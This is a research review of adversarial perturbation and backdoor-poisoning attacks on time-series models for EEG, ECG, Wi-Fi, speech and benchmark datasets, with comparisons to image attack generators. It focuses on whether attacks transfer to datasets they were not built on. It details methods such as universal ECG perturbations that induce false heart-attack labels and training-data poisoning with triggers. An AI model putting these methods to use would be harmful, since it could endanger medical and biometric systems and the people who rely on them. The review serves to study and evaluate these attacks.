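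Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) presents an attack that passes an EEG recording through a specially designed filter. In one test, a neural network called EEGNet had a balanced accuracy (the average across classes) of 74.0% on clean recordings, 73.0% on noisy ones and 50.1% on filtered ones. For people who were new to the model, the figures were 66.0%, 64.8% and 48.3%. The comparison with noise shows that most of the damage came from the filter's design, since noise alone lowered accuracy by only about one point. The paper's transfer tests are between different models, so they don't show whether the filter would work on another dataset.

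### One perturbation for three collections of heart recordings

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, tested something closer to a reusable attack, a universal perturbation for 12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's activity from 12 angles. They made the perturbation using a large ECG collection, PTB-XL, then tested it on two others, CPSC2018 and Chapman-Shaoxing.

The method limits the perturbation to 0.1 millivolts on some leads and 0.2 on the others. It also restricts it to slow changes, below 15 cycles a second, so that it looks like part of a heartbeat instead of electrical interference. At each step, the attack computes the gradient g of the classifier's error, removes its fast components to get g′, and updates the perturbation v:

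v ← Π(v + α · g′ / ‖g′‖)

α is the step size, and Π limits v to the allowed voltage on each lead. Jia and Liao compared this with an ordinary universal perturbation that they filtered only after computing it. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Model | Filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | the convolutional network used to make the perturbation | 80.27 | 82.46 |
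| PTB-XL | ResNet | 16.60 | 58.09 |
| PTB-XL | convolutional transformer | 34.78 | 30.95 |
| CPSC2018 | convolutional network | 25.26 | 29.20 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | convolutional network | 31.12 | 35.38 |

The perturbation was less than half as effective on the other two datasets as on PTB-XL, but it still fooled the classifier on about a third of recordings. Changing the dataset reduced its effectiveness about as much as switching from the original network to the transformer on PTB-XL. SCAR outperformed the simpler method by a wide margin on the ResNet but by only about four points on the other two datasets.

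Jia and Liao do not define the denominator of the fooling rate or give the classifiers' error rates on unaltered recordings from the new collections. It is also unclear whether they trained a separate classifier for each collection. If they used the PTB-XL classifier throughout, the test does not strictly measure cross-dataset transfer.

In the same study, a perturbation made on Chapman-Shaoxing fooled the classifier on only 8.41% of CPSC2018 recordings, which helps a little with the missing baseline. If the CPSC2018 classifier was the same in both tests, its ordinary errors can account for at most 8.41 of the 29.20 percentage points that the PTB-XL perturbation scored, and the rest would be an effect of that perturbation. The comparison also suggests that the voltage limit alone does not explain the PTB-XL perturbation's success, since the method has the same limits for both perturbations.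 It cannot replace a noise test, though, because the Chapman-Shaoxing perturbation might have used less of the allowed voltage.

Jia and Liao blame the weak result on noise in the Chapman-Shaoxing recordings. They suggest that a model trained on noisy data learns to ignore small fluctuations and so becomes a poor source of perturbations. Such a model should also be harder to fool, but the PTB-XL perturbation did better on Chapman-Shaoxing (35.38%) than on CPSC2018 (29.20%). Either the explanation is incomplete or the Chapman-Shaoxing figure comes from a classifier trained on other data.

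About 90% of SCAR's successful attacks produced the label "myocardial infarction". The perturbation raises the part of the trace just after the main spike, a recognised sign of a heart attack. Imitating a real sign might work on recordings from several hospitals because the sign looks similar in all of them. This makes heart recordings a relatively favourable case for transfer, and the results may not extend to signals that lack such a shared sign.

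### Brain and Wi-Fi signals

Most tests on other signals don't try the attack on a new dataset. For example, *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024) tests attacks on models that identify people from their EEG recordings. In its transferability test, only the model changes, and the attacker has the victim's dataset.

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) tests whether fixed perturbations transfer between users of spellers, which let people type with brain signals. One type of speller detects the P300, a brain response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after the user's intended letter flashes. The other makes each letter flicker at its own rate and detects the matching rhythm in the brain. Perturbations made for one person rarely worked on another person's P300 speller, but they usually worked on the flicker-based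 type. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the device sets the flicker rates, so they are the same for every user, while the shape and timing of the P300 vary from person to person.

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) changes the surroundings instead. The victim model recognises activities from how a moving body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. In one test, the attacker's training data and the victim's data come from different settings within the same dataset, one with a clear path between transmitter and receiver and one without. The paper measures how strong the perturbation must be to reduce the victim to random guessing, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 75% or 80%, depending on the setting. The wearable-sensor study lacks this reference point, so a score of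 75% there could mean either that the attack worked or that the model was guessing even without it.

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, note that earlier transfer attacks on EEG models often assume the same or closely matched data for the source and the target. Their attack needs no access to the victim's training data, but it relies on the public encoder that the victim's model was built from and a few labelled recordings for the same task. The encoder, which developers can download and adapt privately to their own tasks, is a network that turns EEG recordings into general-purpose features.

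The attacker first passes these recordings through the encoder and averages the features for each class to get a typical example, or prototype, p_c. A new recording x with features z(x) then gets a score for each class:

s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c)

The cosine is highest when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The attacker treats these scores as a simple classifier and applies FGSM to it, sending the gradient back through the encoder. The private model takes no part in this process. Cong and colleagues also rescale the features so that those that vary a lot between recordings of the same class don't dominate the comparison. With few recordings, their estimates of this variation are unreliable, so they pull each one towards the average:

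λ̃ = (1 − ρ)λ + ρλ̄

Here λ is the estimated variation in one direction, λ̄ is its average over all directions, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

The attack transferred to private models in tests on three EEG tasks and four encoders, including models whose developers had retrained the whole encoder. It consistently did better than attacks that only pushed the encoder's features away from their original values. However, the attacker must know which encoder the victim uses and have labelled recordings with the same classes. An attacker with a generator trained on an unrelated dataset would have neither that knowledge nor those recordings.

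## Can one generator trained on many time-series datasets work on others?

Most of the attacks described so far are tailored to a single dataset, and those that researchers tried on a second one usually lost much of their effect. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, by contrast, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained one generator on ten datasets, applied it to 13 others without further training, and reached success rates of 69% to 92%. However, their attack is a backdoor, so every victim model had been trained on data that contained the generator's patterns.

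### Planting a weakness instead of finding one

A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, an attacker might add a faint ripple to 10 of the 100 training heartbeats in ECG200 and label all ten "normal". A classifier trained on this data learns to label ordinary heartbeats correctly, but it also learns to associate the ripple with "normal". The attacker can later add the ripple to a heartbeat with an infarction and get the same label. The ripple is called the trigger, and tampering with training data this way is called poisoning.

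If f′ is the classifier trained on the poisoned data, p the trigger and yₜ the attacker's chosen label, the attacker wants

f′(x) = y and f′(x + p) = yₜ

The first condition matters because the owner would notice a classifier that performed badly on ordinary data. Studies of backdoors therefore report both the accuracy on clean series and the share of triggered series that get the label yₜ.

Generators that attack cleanly trained models, such as GENADA or the EEG generator in *Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023), have to exploit weaknesses the victim model already has. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness, but must be able to tamper with the model's training.

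Jiang and colleagues consider two such attackers. One trains the classifier and hands over the finished model. The other can poison only a tenth of the series in the training set, and the victim then trains a classifier on that set as usual. The tests of the universal generator assume the second, weaker attacker.

### Ten datasets, one set of weights

To make a generator for a single dataset, Jiang and colleagues first train a classifier on clean data for 20 epochs. They then alternate between updating the generator, so that the classifier is more likely to give triggered series the target label, and training the classifier on a mixture of clean and triggered series, so that it learns to link the triggers with that label. The two networks therefore adapt to each other, whereas GENADA's victim keeps the same weights. No trigger may change a reading by more than 10% of the series' range (its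 highest value minus its lowest).

The universal generator is trained on ten merged datasets, with their class labels reorganised into one set. Each round of training draws random series and a random target class from this pool, then runs the same two steps. The generator receives only the series as input, not the target class, so it has little opportunity to make triggers that resemble any particular class. It probably produces patterns that a classifier can easily learn to recognise, whatever their label.

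The design also accepts series of any length. The generator has three convolutional layers, which compute each output from 15, 21 and 8 neighbouring values respectively. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, so 96 readings produce 96 outputs and 1,092 produce 1,092. The fully connected layers that follow process each time step separately, so they also work with any length, whereas those in the student that Karim and colleagues used require a fixed length.

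Together, the three convolutions span 15 + 20 + 7 = 42 readings, so the change to any one reading can depend only on the 42 readings around it. That is 30% of a heartbeat in ECG5000 and less than 4% of a series in Haptics, a dataset of motion recordings. The generator therefore responds to local features, such as slopes and spikes, and not to the overall shape of a long series. This probably helps it work on new datasets, since slopes and spikes occur in almost all of them.

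Two other choices make the generator easier to reuse. The 10% limit scales with each series' range, and Jiang and colleagues apply the generator separately to each channel of a multichannel series. The design does not adjust for sampling rate.

### Were the test datasets new to the generator?

Jiang and colleagues trained on the first 11 UCR datasets except BirdChicken, which they kept for testing. They don't name the ten, but one can work them out from an alphabetical list on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Without the multivariate entries, the ten are ACSF1, Adiac, the three AllGestureWiimote gesture datasets, ArrowHead, BME, Beef, BeetleFly and either CBF or Car, depending on how one sorts capital letters.

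None of these is a test dataset. After BirdChicken, the next UCR test datasets in alphabetical order are Earthquakes and ECG5000, which come well after the first 11. The other five test datasets are from a separate multivariate archive.

The training pool includes BeetleFly, a dataset drawn from the same collection of images as BirdChicken. In both datasets, each series consists of 512 distances from the centre of an animal's outline. The universal generator had its highest success rate on BirdChicken, but a generator trained on BirdChicken itself did slightly better, so the dataset may simply be easy to backdoor.

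Taking the training datasets in alphabetical order is sensible because it leaves little room to pick favourable ones. But Jiang and colleagues call the 13 test datasets "representative" without explaining how they chose them, although Dau and colleagues ask anyone who tests on only part of the UCR archive to give a reason.

### Results on three types of classifier

For each test dataset, Jiang and colleagues ran 10% of the training series through the universal generator and relabelled them as the dataset's first class. They then trained three classifiers on the result: a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a ResNet and an LSTM. The table gives percentages averaged over the 13 datasets. The fixed-noise baseline adds the same repeating pattern, modelled on power-line interference, to every poisoned series.

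| Classifier | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoning by the universal generator | Success of the universal generator | Success of a generator trained for each dataset | Success of fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 79 | 76 | 81 | 82 | 75 |
| ResNet | 79 | 76 | 81 | 82 | 75 |
| LSTM | 78 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 72 |

The universal generator's success rate ranged from 68.6%, for the LSTM on the gesture dataset UWave, to 92.0%, for the TCN and the ResNet on BirdChicken. Its rate was at most four percentage points lower than that of a generator trained for the specific dataset, and sometimes up to 2.6 points higher. The four-point gap was on BirdChicken, where it amounts to fewer than two of the 40 series.

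The universal generator's effect on clean accuracy ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, with an average fall of about three. The generators trained for each dataset lowered clean accuracy by about five points on average, and accuracy was higher with the universal generator in 36 of the 39 combinations of dataset and classifier. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this advantage.

The success rate is a share of the triggered test series, but the paper doesn't specify whether these include series that already belonged to the target class. They probably don't, because in another experiment a defence reduced the success of a fixed trigger on BirdChicken from 52% to zero with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Half of the series in BirdChicken belong to each class, so the rate would have stayed near 50% if it had included series from the target class.

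The success rate may still include series that the classifier would have given the target label without a trigger. This matters most on KickvsPunch, which has only 26 series in two classes. The cleanly trained classifiers were only 51% to 54% accurate there, little better than guessing, so they may already have given the target label to about half of the series from the other class. This makes the 77% to 80% success rate on this dataset less impressive.

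The training procedure may also have made the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when a classifier reached its best clean accuracy and attack success on validation data. A real victim who didn't know about the trigger could not use attack success to decide when to stop.

### How much does the victim's training contribute?

The generator passes a fairly strict test, since its weights stayed the same on 13 datasets that it had not been trained on. However, each victim model had been trained on series that carried the generator's patterns and the target label. The attacker also needed access to a tenth of the new dataset's training series.

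Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the patterns can fool an ordinary model, which one could test by giving triggered series to a classifier trained only on clean data. They also did not try a generator with random weights, which would show how much the pooled training adds.

The fixed noise requires no training and doesn't depend on the dataset, yet it succeeded 64% to 81% of the time, averaging 74% compared with 80% for the universal generator. It did slightly better than the generator in two of the 39 combinations. Most of the success therefore seems to come from poisoning, which can train a classifier to respond to almost any consistent pattern.

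The comparison is not quite fair to the generator, because the noise was larger. The noise averaged 10% of a series' range, while the triggers from the dataset-specific generators averaged 2.1%. Jiang and colleagues describe the universal triggers as equally hard to notice, but give no measurements for them. If they are right, the generator's main advantage may be that it needs a much smaller change. Testing the noise at 2% would have made this clearer.

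Research on forecasters includes the missing comparison with clean models. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, studied attacks that plant a trigger in the training series and then alter the readings that follow it, so that the forecaster learns to predict the attacker's pattern. They show that for an ideal forecaster f* trained to minimise squared error,

f*(X) − E[Y₀ | X] = E[Δ | X], for every history X that ends with the trigger

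Y₀ is what would have followed naturally, and Δ is the attacker's change to it. The left side is how far the backdoor shifts the forecast, and the right side is the attacker's average change after such histories. If the attacker plants triggers but doesn't change the readings that follow them, Δ is zero and the forecaster learns no malicious response.

An experiment on traffic data is consistent with this. Obioma and colleagues measured the share of forecasts that were closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true future, then subtracted the share when the trigger was absent. For an attack called BackTime, the difference was 0.806. It fell to 0.023 when they kept the triggers in the training data but removed the altered readings.

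They also tested the triggers on cleanly trained forecasters, averaging the results over five datasets and six architectures. BackTime's effect was 0.644 on poisoned models and only 0.115 on clean ones. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TDBA, an attack that lets the attacker choose where in the forecast the pattern appears. TDBA's effect was 0.185 on poisoned models and 0.207 on clean ones. A trigger can therefore influence a model that has never trained on it, which is a good reason to measure this effect rather than assume it is zero. But both attacks use triggers made for the victim model's own dataset, so these figures don't measure transfer to new data.

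Other evidence suggests that a trigger's shape need not matter much. For a European Space Agency competition, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, made 45 poisoned versions of one clean model that forecasts spacecraft readings. Each version had its own trigger and was fine-tuned until it repeated that trigger in the forecast, which the clean model doesn't do. The same starting model could thus learn 45 different triggers, none of which relied on a weakness specific to its shape.

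### What later backdoor attacks do with new data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test with a trained trigger generator and held-out datasets. Much of the later work fits triggers more closely to one dataset or model. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), BackTime optimises its triggers on the dataset it poisons, and TDBA extends this approach. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that earlier triggers borrowed from image research are ineffective on time series. According to *BadTime* (2025), that paper's method, FreqBack, measures which frequencies a model is most sensitive to and builds triggers for that model.

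Some backdoors carry over to new datasets through the victim model's weights. *BadTime* describes an older attack, BackTransfer, that plants a trigger in a pretrained classifier. Developers who adapt this classifier to their own task can inherit the backdoor. The attack depends on those poisoned weights, so it would not work on a model trained independently.

In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who has the victim model's weights but knows nothing about its training data. The attacker takes an unrelated dataset, resizes its series to fit the victim and perturbs them until the victim assigns some to each of its classes. The attacker then continues training the victim on these series in place of the original data, with and without a trigger, and tries to keep its outputs on series without the trigger the same.

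Skipping the perturbation step can make the attack much less successful. For one network on ECG5000, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43.2% when Dong and colleagues used the unrelated series without perturbing them, probably because too few of them resembled the victim's classes.

Across eight UCR datasets and four architectures, a fixed trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, while clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. Some of the successes came from classifiers that no longer worked on clean data. On TwoPatterns, which has four classes, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on one network, but clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9%. A classifier that gave every series the target label would have much the same scores. Even where the attack worked as intended, the attacker had to retrain each victim model, which took 1,000 epochs in these experiments.

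## What have image and audio attack generators shown on datasets they never saw?

Image researchers have trained attack generators on one dataset and used them, without retraining, against classifiers for another, which few time-series studies have tried. The best of these generators cut the accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers by about half. However, those generators were trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack was much weaker in a test where the attacker had neither ImageNet's photographs nor an ImageNet classifier.

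### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) gave the first demonstration of an attack generator working on a dataset it never saw. They trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images or 10,000 chest X-rays, then used them to alter ImageNet photographs. The generator outputs a new image, and the attack clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel is 120 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε is 10, an output of 200 becomes 130.

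As in GENADA, a classifier with frozen weights guides the training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the classifier's scores a′ for the altered image:

CE = −log( exp(a′ᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ) )

Here y is the original image's class, for which the classifier's own prediction can serve, and training tries to make the loss as large as possible. Naseer and colleagues use a "relativistic" loss instead, which replaces each score with its change from the original image's score a:

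RCE = −log( exp(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

Suppose the classifier gives three classes the scores (6, 2, 1), and an early version of the generator changes them to (5, 2, 1). The classifier is still 94% confident in the first class, so the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that class's score is only −0.06. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the scores, (−1, 0, 0), and its gradient is −0.84. The generator therefore gets a strong training signal even while the classifier is confident, when the gradient that GATN takes as an input almost vanishes.

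Naseer and colleagues argue that this contrast between clean and altered images doesn't depend on the kind of image, and so carries over to new domains. With paintings as training images and a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other networks by 7 to 9 percentage points. All these networks were ImageNet classifiers, though, so the comparison shows better transfer between models. In a closer test of the claim, they split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes and trained classifiers from scratch on each. The relativistic loss also did better on the classes that were new to the attack, although they show this result only in a chart.

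### What exactly was new to the attacker?

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% for generators trained on other kinds of images. In the tests behind that figure, the photographs were new to the generator, but both the surrogate and the victim had been trained on ImageNet. The table gives fooling rates for ε = 10, as percentages of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Like Baronov and colleagues' fooling rate, these count every changed label.

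| Surrogate (trained on ImageNet) | Generator's training images | Victim: VGG-16 | Victim: VGG-19 | Victim: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.6 | 99.0 | 47.9 |
| VGG-16 | Comics | 99.8 | 99.6 | 58.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.8 | 99.4 | 52.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 87.0 | 85.9 | 98.0 |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.9 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.4 | 93.3 | 99.0 |

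The rates near 99% are for attacks on the surrogate itself or a closely related model. Replacing ImageNet photographs with paintings or comics made little difference, and in one case comics did better. An attacker who has a classifier trained on the victim's data can apparently attack the victim without that data. The TrojanTime attacker was in a similar position, with access to the victim's weights and an unrelated dataset.

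A stricter test also takes away the ImageNet surrogate. Naseer and colleagues replaced it with ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and added random noise of the same maximum size as a baseline. These are the fooling rates on ImageNet photographs, in per cent:

| Perturbation | VGG-19, ε = 10 | ResNet-50, ε = 10 | DenseNet-121, ε = 10 | VGG-19, ε = 32 | ResNet-50, ε = 32 | DenseNet-121, ε = 32 |
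|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 87.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

A generator trained on paintings had a fooling rate of 85.9% on VGG-19 when its surrogate was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and 47.1% when its surrogate was ChexNet. With the ResNet-152 surrogate, training the generator on paintings instead of ImageNet lowered the rate by only seven points. The surrogate's training seems to have mattered more than the generator's training images, although the surrogates' different architectures may explain some of the 38.8-point gap.

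The X-ray generator was trained without natural images or an ImageNet classifier, so it best matches an attacker who moves between unrelated time-series datasets. At ε = 10 it beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by less than four on the other two networks. The paper's conclusion quotes success rates of about 88% and 72%, but these are for ε = 32, an eighth of the full pixel range, where noise alone changed 40% to 61% of the predictions. Even this test may overstate how well the attack transfers, because developers often build medical classifiers by retraining an ImageNet network. If ChexNet was built that way, it learned some of its features from ImageNet, the dataset the victim networks were trained on.

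### Birds, cars and aircraft

Most later studies reverse the direction, training the generator on ImageNet with the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 as the surrogate. They then attack classifiers for three specialised datasets: CUB-200-2011 (200 classes of bird), Stanford Cars (196 classes) and FGVC Aircraft (100 classes). The victim classifiers have their own training images, labels and architectures, and the images for these datasets are 448 by 448 pixels instead of 224 by 224. This is strictly cross-dataset transfer, but the subjects are not entirely new, because ImageNet also contains photographs of birds, cars and aircraft.

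Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, tried to improve transfer by separating an image's frequencies. They treat the low and high frequencies as specific to a dataset, and the middle ones, which carry much of an object's shape, as common to many. During training, they slightly randomise the low and high frequencies of each photograph. They then compare the surrogate's internal features for the clean and altered images, using cosine similarity (sim), and minimise

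L = sim(zₘ, z′ₘ) − sim(zₗₕ, z′ₗₕ)

together with a similar term for the whole image. Here zₘ stands for the features of the middle frequencies, zₗₕ for those of the low and high ones, and the primes mark the altered image. Minimising L pushes the middle-frequency features apart and keeps the others together, so the attack concentrates on what the datasets supposedly share. Without either step, the victims' average accuracy under attack was 51.1%. Randomisation alone reduced it to 46.2%, the new loss alone to 45.4%, and both together to 44.1%.

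The same researchers then brought in CLIP, a public model that learned from 400 million captioned images to represent pictures and text in a common space. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, add this loss to the surrogate's:

‖φ′ − τ′‖² + max(0, α − ‖φ′ − τ‖)²

Here φ′ represents the altered image, τ the name of its true class and τ′ the name of a class that the original image does not resemble. Minimising the loss moves the altered image towards the wrong name and pushes it at least α away from the right one. The method needs labelled images and takes about 33 hours to train, compared with 12 for a simpler generator.

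The table gives the victims' accuracy, in per cent, for ε = 10. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Naseer and colleagues' method | FACL-Attack | Prompt-driven method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 87.3 | 69.7 | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| Birds | SENet154 | 86.8 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 49.2 |
| Birds | SE-ResNet101 | 86.6 | 71.0 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 75.9 | 26.6 | 22.6 |
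| Cars | SENet154 | 93.4 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Cars | SE-ResNet101 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| Aircraft | ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 71.5 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| Aircraft | SENet154 | 92.1 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 53.8 |
| Aircraft | SE-ResNet101 | 91.8 | 63.4 | 48.5 | 47.3 |
| Average | | 90.8 | 69.9 | 44.1 | 43.9 |

The 2019 method lowered average accuracy by 21 points and the two 2024 methods by about 47. On average, adding CLIP barely improved on FACL-Attack. The size of the perturbation mattered much more. At ε = 6, the prompt-driven attack lowered accuracy by only 19 points, to 72.1%. These comparisons do not include random noise, which probably explains little of a 47-point fall but could explain a good part of a 19-point one.

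Against a ResNet-50, the prompt-driven attack was no weaker on new datasets than on ImageNet. It removed 72% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet and 74% to 83% on the three new datasets. The same attack was much less effective against a different architecture, removing only 10% of the accuracy of ViT-L/16, a large transformer trained for ImageNet.

One likely reason the attacks transfer is that the models have a common origin. The bird dataset has only 5,994 training images, and developers of such specialised classifiers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet. If these victims began that way, they may have kept many of the features that the generator learned to disturb, even though they had their own data and labels. The test would then measure transfer between related models, which is realistic for images but is weaker evidence about classifiers that developers train independently.

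Progress since then has been modest. *AIM* (2025), which uses an additional image to guide the generator, again trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. *NAT* (2025), which trains generators to disturb individual neurons in the surrogate, reduced average accuracy on the bird, car and aircraft test to 40.9%. Accuracy fell to 18.0% when the attacker could query the victim 10 times, and to 12.4% with 40 queries. These lower figures aren't comparable with the single-attempt result, because the attacker could keep trying until an attack worked.

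### What the 2026 benchmark measures

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and reran them under common conditions. All its experiments use the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, so they measure transfer between models. The review discusses transfer between datasets and domains but does not test it.

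Wang and colleagues measured the share of altered images that the victim misclassified, with ε = 16. The best untargeted generator, a 2021 method called LTP, averaged 75.1% across eight ordinary models and five defences. Naseer and colleagues' 2019 method averaged 69.6%, and the other five generators averaged between 42.9% and 58.5%. VGG-16 misclassified 99.2% of the 2019 method's images, but the transformer ViT misclassified only 38.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks of other types did no better than older baselines, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers. The table of generators includes neither of the 2024 methods, so it can't confirm the lead of those methods.

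### Target classes that were not in the training data

A targeted attack can lose its label when it moves to a new dataset. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, get around this by giving the generator an example of the target instead of a label. It receives the image to alter, xₛ, together with features of an image from the target class, xₜ. Training minimises

D(F(G(xₛ, xₜ)), F(xₜ)) + 0.5 · D(F(G(xₛ, xₜ) − xₛ), F(xₜ))

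F is a pretrained network that extracts features, and D is one minus the cosine similarity. The first term makes the altered image resemble the target in F's features, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone. Because neither term includes a class label, the attacker can supply a target image from a class absent from training.

Sun and colleagues trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, with ε = 16. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the victim gave the label the attacker wanted.

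| Victim | Target class used in training | New target class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 96.6 | 41.7 |
| VGG-19 | 82.2 | 26.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3 | 5.9 |
| ViT | 20.8 | 1.4 |

An earlier generator that takes labels as input reached at most 0.15% on new classes, so the example image clearly helps. The paper's text gives 41.69% as the rate against VGG-19, but its table shows this is the rate against the surrogate. The target classes were new only to the generator, since the surrogate and the victims could recognise them, and all the photographs came from ImageNet. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains on the same 200 classes but adds other datasets in the evaluation.

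A time-series attacker could copy this idea by using a normal heartbeat from the new dataset as the target. But it would need such a heartbeat, and a feature extractor that represents beats from both datasets in a comparable way.

### Speech and other sounds

Sound is a time series, so audio generators are in one respect closer to the question than image generators. In *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2020) built a generator on Wave-U-Net, a convolutional network that accepts recordings of different lengths. The generator learns a separate set of features for each target class and adds the chosen set halfway through the network, so one generator can target any of the victim model's labels. Training minimises the victim's error on the target label plus a penalty on perturbation size, while gradually tightening a limit on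 how much each reading can change.

The generator was up to 214 times as fast as an existing attack that optimises each perturbation separately, and had a comparable success rate. A second version produces one universal perturbation. Compared with an existing universal attack, its fooling rate was 37 percentage points higher in the white-box setting and 30 points higher in the black-box setting.

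Xie and colleagues tested three systems, each with its own dataset: spoken commands, speaker recognition and environmental sounds. The method succeeded on all three, which shows that it is versatile, as GATN's results on 42 datasets did, but none of these was a test on a held-out dataset. The class features would also hinder reuse, because a generator trained on spoken commands has none for a siren, for example.

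*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, did change the dataset. It describes an attack on live speech recognition. The system transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict the next words. A generator then combines the sound and the predicted text into a three-second perturbation, which the attacker plays over the speech that follows. When the speech had 100 times the power of the perturbation, the share of words the recogniser got wrong rose from 2% to as much as 36%.

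One audio study trained one generator on LibriSpeech and another on Common Voice, two collections of recorded speech, to see whether each would work on the other collection. The default victim was a single recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, so this test apparently changed the speech but not the victim. This is the same situation as attacking two companies that use one public forecaster. Both collections are also in English, and a recogniser has the same task on both.

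*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) trained a generator on LibriSpeech to disguise who is speaking, then applied it to two other datasets, VoxCeleb and AIShell. The perturbations still interfered with speaker verification on VoxCeleb, as shown by the drop in error rate when defences partly removed them. The study mainly tested whether a defender can remove the perturbations, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the attack transfers.

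### Why photographs are an easier case

Image attack generators are trained on a single dataset large and varied enough to overlap with many others. Time-series researchers have no equivalent dataset for classification, and many UCR datasets have only a few hundred series.

Almost all photographs also share a format of three colour channels with values from 0 to 255, so ε = 10 is about 4% of the range whatever the picture shows. Doubling a photograph's width and height doesn't change what it shows, and a convolutional generator can process both sizes. Time series have no common format, and stretching one changes the speed of whatever it records. An attacker can normalise two datasets to the same numerical scale, but a change of 0.1 standard deviations may still be an obvious fault in one and ordinary noise in the other.

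Even the middle frequencies that FACL-Attack relies on, which tend to carry the outlines of objects in photographs, have no obvious counterpart in time series. If a heartbeat and a day of electricity use each have 96 readings, a pattern that repeats 20 times is a rapid tremor in the heartbeat but might be a refrigerator switching on and off in the electricity data. There is no reason to expect that a generator trained to disturb this band in heartbeats would affect a classifier of homes.

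Finally, image classifiers often inherit features from ImageNet, whereas researchers usually train a UCR classifier from scratch on its own small dataset. Pretrained forecasters could eventually provide a similar shared base for time series, but the cross-dataset attacks on sensor and heart recordings had none to exploit.

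## What must two datasets share for a perturbation to carry over, and how can that be tested?

A perturbation made for one linear model works on another to the extent that the two models' weights have the same signs at the same readings. A difference in timing, sampling rate or scale can therefore be enough to stop an attack from transferring. Deep networks are more complicated, but the linear case still suggests what a proper test of cross-dataset transfer should measure. None of the time-series studies described so far ran such a test in full.

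### How much two sets of weights agree

The formula given earlier for two linear models of the same heartbeats comes from adding up the perturbation's effect at each reading. Suppose the first model has weights w and the second, trained on a different dataset, has weights u. Adding ε · sign(w) to a series of n readings changes the second model's score by

ε · Σ uₜ · sign(wₜ), over all readings t

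To keep the arithmetic simple, let every weight in u have the same size m. Each reading where the two signs agree adds εm to the score, and each reading where they differ subtracts εm. If the signs agree at a share q of the readings, the total is

ε · m · n · q − ε · m · n · (1 − q) = ε · m · n · (2q − 1)

For a series of 150 readings, with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.02, this gives:

| Share of readings where the signs agree (q) | Change in the second model's score |
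|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
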